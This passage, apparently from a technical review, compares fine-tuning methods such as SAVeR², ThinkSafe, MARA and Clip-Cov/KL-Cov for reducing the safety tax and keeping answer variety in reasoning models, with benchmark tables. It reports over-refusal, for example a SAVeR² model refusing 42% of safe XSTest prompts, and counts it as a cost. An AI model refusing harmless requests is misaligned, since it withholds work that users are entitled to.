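This still turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4) but leaves (3, 4) unchanged. They prove that, to first order, the safety part of a step can no longer lower the reasoning reward. Losses can still build up from second-order terms, and the proof covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training mix.

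One refinement keeps more of the safety gradient by computing $g_r$ only from the reasoning examples that conflict least with that gradient. This seems to work against the method's purpose, because the excluded examples are the ones that most need protection.

Besides projection, SAVeR² uses a warm-up on 100 examples, followed by GRPO training on harmful prompts mixed with mathematics, code and other problems. Each reply to a harmful prompt can earn four rewards: for recognising the danger in its reasoning, for containing nothing harmful, for a final answer that agrees with the reasoning, and for offering something useful alongside the refusal. GPT-4o grades all four, following a guide that another language model writes for each prompt. This grading is more detailed than a single safe-or-unsafe score, but it is much less verifiable than running code against tests, even though the team calls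 the rewards verifiable.

Average accuracy on five general tests went from 45.9% to 47.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion, and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, so the claim of "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is too strong. Without projection, that model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. Leaving the mathematics and code out of the training mix lowered scores at least as much. The low safety tax is therefore partly due to continued training on reasoning, which most rival methods did not include.

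But the version of the model with these scores refused 42% of XSTest's safe prompts. Another version, trained on harmless prompts that look harmful, refused 10%.

ThinkSafe and SAVeR² both report results for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, so they can be roughly compared. The results in the StrongREJECT column are not fully comparable because the SAVeR² tests included disguised versions of the prompts.

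| DeepSeek 7B | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ThinkSafe | 63.6% | 53.2% | 1.2% |
| After ThinkSafe | 41.9% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Before SAVeR² | 49.8% | 46.8% | 3% |
| After SAVeR², no harmless prompts | 0.4% | 1.6% | 42% |
| After SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 3.5% | 4.4% | 10% |

SAVeR² makes the model far safer but also makes it refuse more harmless requests. ThinkSafe doesn't add such refusals, but its model still answers four in ten harmful requests, and few companies would release a model that does. On Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took about 3 hours to generate its data and train on it, compared with 21 hours for reinforcement learning using GRPO with a safety reward. ThinkSafe produced the safer model, while the GRPO model scored slightly higher on reasoning (45.7% to 44.0%). Lee and colleagues suggest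 combining the two approaches by starting reinforcement learning from a model trained on its own refusals.

### Paying more for rare good answers

None of these methods tries to keep a model's answers varied. The optimum under a KL penalty leaves two equally good answers in their old proportions, so GX-Chen and colleagues asked what reward would make them equally likely. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), starts by choosing a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one that the reference model finds most probable, $z$, as an anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their old reward, and every good answer $y$ gets

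$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the earlier example, three answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two are correct, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first correct answer is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. The second is half as likely, so its reward rises to $1 + 0.5\ln 2$, or about 1.35. At the optimum, both correct answers have a probability of 0.494, and the wrong one has 0.011. With the ordinary reward, the correct answers would have had probabilities of 0.657 and 0.328.

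In the task where a model had to output 1 or 2, nearly all ordinary runs settled on one number. Many MARA runs gave both about equally often and still learned the format.

The results on open-ended questions are less impressive. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model and tested it on other prompts. The better of two MARA versions gave 4.62 clearly different answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 after GRPO and 4.01 before training. It also scored highest on a second reward model that was not used in training. But the average difference in meaning between its answers was 0.193, the same as after GRPO and below the 0.220 before training. The gain in clearly different answers is under two standard errors, so the safest reading is that MARA improved quality without narrowing the answers further.

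A drug discovery test had a similar outcome. With MARA, a model that writes molecules as text found somewhat more high-scoring molecules, but these molecules did not cover a wider range of chemical structures.

MARA requires changing only two lines of code, but it relies on the threshold to separate good answers from bad ones. Among the answers that pass, it gives the most unusual one the highest reward, so if a reward model gives nonsense a passing score, MARA gives that nonsense extra reward. This matters a good deal when a reward model scores replies for safety, but little when a program checks the answer.

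### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues tried to stop entropy from collapsing during training rather than change its end point. They first tried the usual remedies, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the reference model. The bonus did almost nothing at a weight of 0.001, held entropy steady without improving the results at 0.005, and made entropy explode at 0.01. The KL penalty also steadied entropy, but accuracy fell.

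Their own methods single out the tokens that do most to lower entropy. With $A_i$ for the advantage of token $y_i$ and bars for averages over the batch, each token gets a score of

$$c_i = \big(\log\pi(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

Suppose a token's log-probability is 2 above average and its advantage is 1.5 above average. Its score is the product, 3, and reinforcing it concentrates more probability on an already likely token. If the log-probability is instead 2 below average, with the same advantage, the score is −3, and reinforcing the token spreads probability more evenly.

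Clip-Cov skips updates for 0.02% of tokens, chosen at random from those with very high scores. KL-Cov penalises any change in the probability of the top-scoring 0.2% of tokens (0.02% for the larger model). Changing how so few tokens were trained kept entropy more than ten times as high as in the ordinary run after that run's entropy had levelled off.

| Average over seven mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
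|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| With Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| With KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The largest gains were on hard problems. On AIME 2025, KL-Cov raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.2% to 30.8%. These results show that a model learns more when it keeps exploring during training, but accuracy doesn't measure how varied the finished model's answers are. Pass@k curves for the finished models would help show whether exploring during training also leads to more exploration afterwards.

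### Protecting the choice of subject

Reward changes come too late if SFT has already removed most of the variety. In May 2026, Springer and colleagues proposed a way to protect it during SFT. They describe an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the result of two choices, what to write about ($z$) and how to write it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q(y \mid x, z)$$

SFT is supposed to improve $Q$, but it also overwrites $R$.

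To keep the two apart, the team wrote $z$ out as text. A language model labelled each chunk of the pretraining text with short tags for things like topic, location and characters, and the new model learned to write the tags before the text. The answers in the SFT data also had tags, but these were excluded from the loss, so fine-tuning didn't train the model to favour the tags common in that data. In use, the model writes its own tags and then an answer to match, and the user sees only the answer.

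| Variety of stories (higher is more varied) | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

The method closed 73%, 56% and 85% of the gap between the SFT and base models at the three sizes. Accuracy hardly changed. At 2.5 billion parameters, it averaged 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without across nine reasoning and knowledge tests. This is the clearest result among the attempts to keep variety, and it also confirms that SFT narrows a model partly by teaching it what to write about.

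This method is also the most expensive, because a developer has to label the pretraining corpus with a capable language model (the team used one with 30 billion parameters) and then pretrain from scratch. When the team added tags only at the SFT stage, most of the benefit disappeared, so a developer cannot apply the method to an existing model.

The method may not suit safety tuning either. Declining a request is a choice about content, and the method stops SFT from changing those choices. If a tag marked an answer as a refusal, the model would learn how to phrase refusals but not when to refuse. A developer could let training update the tags on harmful prompts and protect them on all others, but that would need testing. Springer's team studied variety and did not measure safety.

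### Restoring the other side of a question

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer studied models that could no longer take up a perspective opposed to their training. One of the two remedies they propose is the short round of recognition questions described earlier, which restored steerability in their Llama models and mostly kept the trained default. This combination would let a developer choose a default view without taking the alternatives away from users. The evidence comes from two-option questions and would be more convincing if the same training also improved free-form answers.

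Another proposal is to set a target mix of perspectives and train toward it, instead of always rewarding one side. This is simple in principle with SFT. If 70% of the examples take the individualist side and 30% the collectivist side, a model that fits the data will answer in roughly those proportions.

Setting the proportions of different answers is much harder with rewards. Under the KL-penalty formula, two answers that start out equally likely end up at 70 to 30 only if their rewards differ by $\beta\ln(7/3)$, or about $0.85\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the difference is less than a thousandth of a point, and no reward model is that precise. A developer could instead use MARA's method of adding a bonus to each answer's reward, chosen to produce the desired proportions. Someone would still have to choose those proportions, which is a political question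 on many of the topics where variety matters most.

### Whether prompting is enough

Changes to training would be unnecessary if users could recover variety through prompting. The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* reports that they can, by asking the model for several answers at once with a probability for each. But Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured diversity across the Olmo 3 checkpoints and concluded that changes at inference cannot undo its collapse.

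The two tests have little in common. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers separately, so no answer could depend on the others. At inference, they suppressed the chain of thought but did not ask for a varied set, so their result does not rule out that a different request would produce more varied answers. In verbalized sampling, the model's earlier answers are in its context as it writes the next, so it can avoid repeating them. The same was true when West and Potts asked models for ten random numbers at a time.

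The story test by Springer and colleagues falls between the two because it included a request for several different stories in one reply. That request recovered only part of the loss, so a claim of full recovery would need a comparison with the base model on the same measure.

Partial recovery may be enough for an agent. An agent with a failing program can list five possible causes before testing any of them, and the list only needs to include the right one. Poor judgment is the more serious obstacle. The models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work, and a longer list does not help an agent that always picks its first idea.

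### Large models and long tasks

Most of these methods have results only for small models. The exception is SAVeR², which trained DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, for 500 steps on 1,024 chips. The share of replies whose reasoning correctly identified the danger rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. SAVeR² did not compare mathematics or code scores at that size, so the method's safety tax on a very large reasoning model is still mostly unknown.

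These methods were all tested on single questions, stories or molecules, and Lee and colleagues leave agent settings for future work. Only OpenAI changed training specifically for long tasks, by teaching a model to remember its instructions, and it gave no figures for the benefit.

Safety data that preserves long reasoning seems the most likely to help agents, because written reasoning protected Qwen3 models from their own earlier mistakes in the running-total task. Projection looks harder to extend because it needs a gradient for whatever it protects, and a gradient from a task with hundreds of steps would be far noisier and take far more compute than one from 200 short answers. A small first test would be to train two copies of one reasoning model, one on the original DirectRefusal data and one on the rewritten data, and count how many turns each can keep a correct running total.

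| Method | Change | Main evidence | Cost or weakness | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGR | Model rewrites safety data in its own words | Accuracy of 48.7% instead of 18.5% after DirectRefusal | Nine-point tax remains; slightly less safe | 32B |
| ThinkSafe | Model writes its own refusals on instruction | Qwen3-4B: harmful replies down from 38.2% to 9.6%, reasoning up | Weak on some models; needs a model that can already recognise harm | 8B |
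| Orthogonal projection | Removes all overlap with general gradients | IFEval at 64.0% instead of 51.9% | About 60% more training time; over-refusal unmeasured | 8B |
| SAVeR² | Four graded safety rewards; removes harmful overlap only | Near-zero harmful replies, little change in average accuracy | Reinforcement learning with a model as grader; more over-refusal | 671B |
| MARA | Raises the reward of rarer good answers | Both numbers survive in the 1-or-2 task | Rewards oddities if the threshold is wrong; small gains in chat | 3B |
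| Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | Restrains the few tokens that lower entropy most | Up to 6.4 points more in mathematics | Settings need tuning; variety of final answers unmeasured | 32B |
| Tags in pretraining | Protects the choice of subject during SFT | Up to 85% of lost story variety kept | New pretraining run; may block learning when to refuse | 2.5B |
| Recognition training | Asks which action fits a value | Steerability back above 90% | Two-option questions only | Llama 3.1 |
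| Target mix of perspectives | Trains toward chosen proportions | A proposal | Hard to reach with rewards; someone must choose the mix | None |
| Asking for several answers | New prompt, no training | More varied stories, still below base models | Longer replies; someone must choose among them | 72B |
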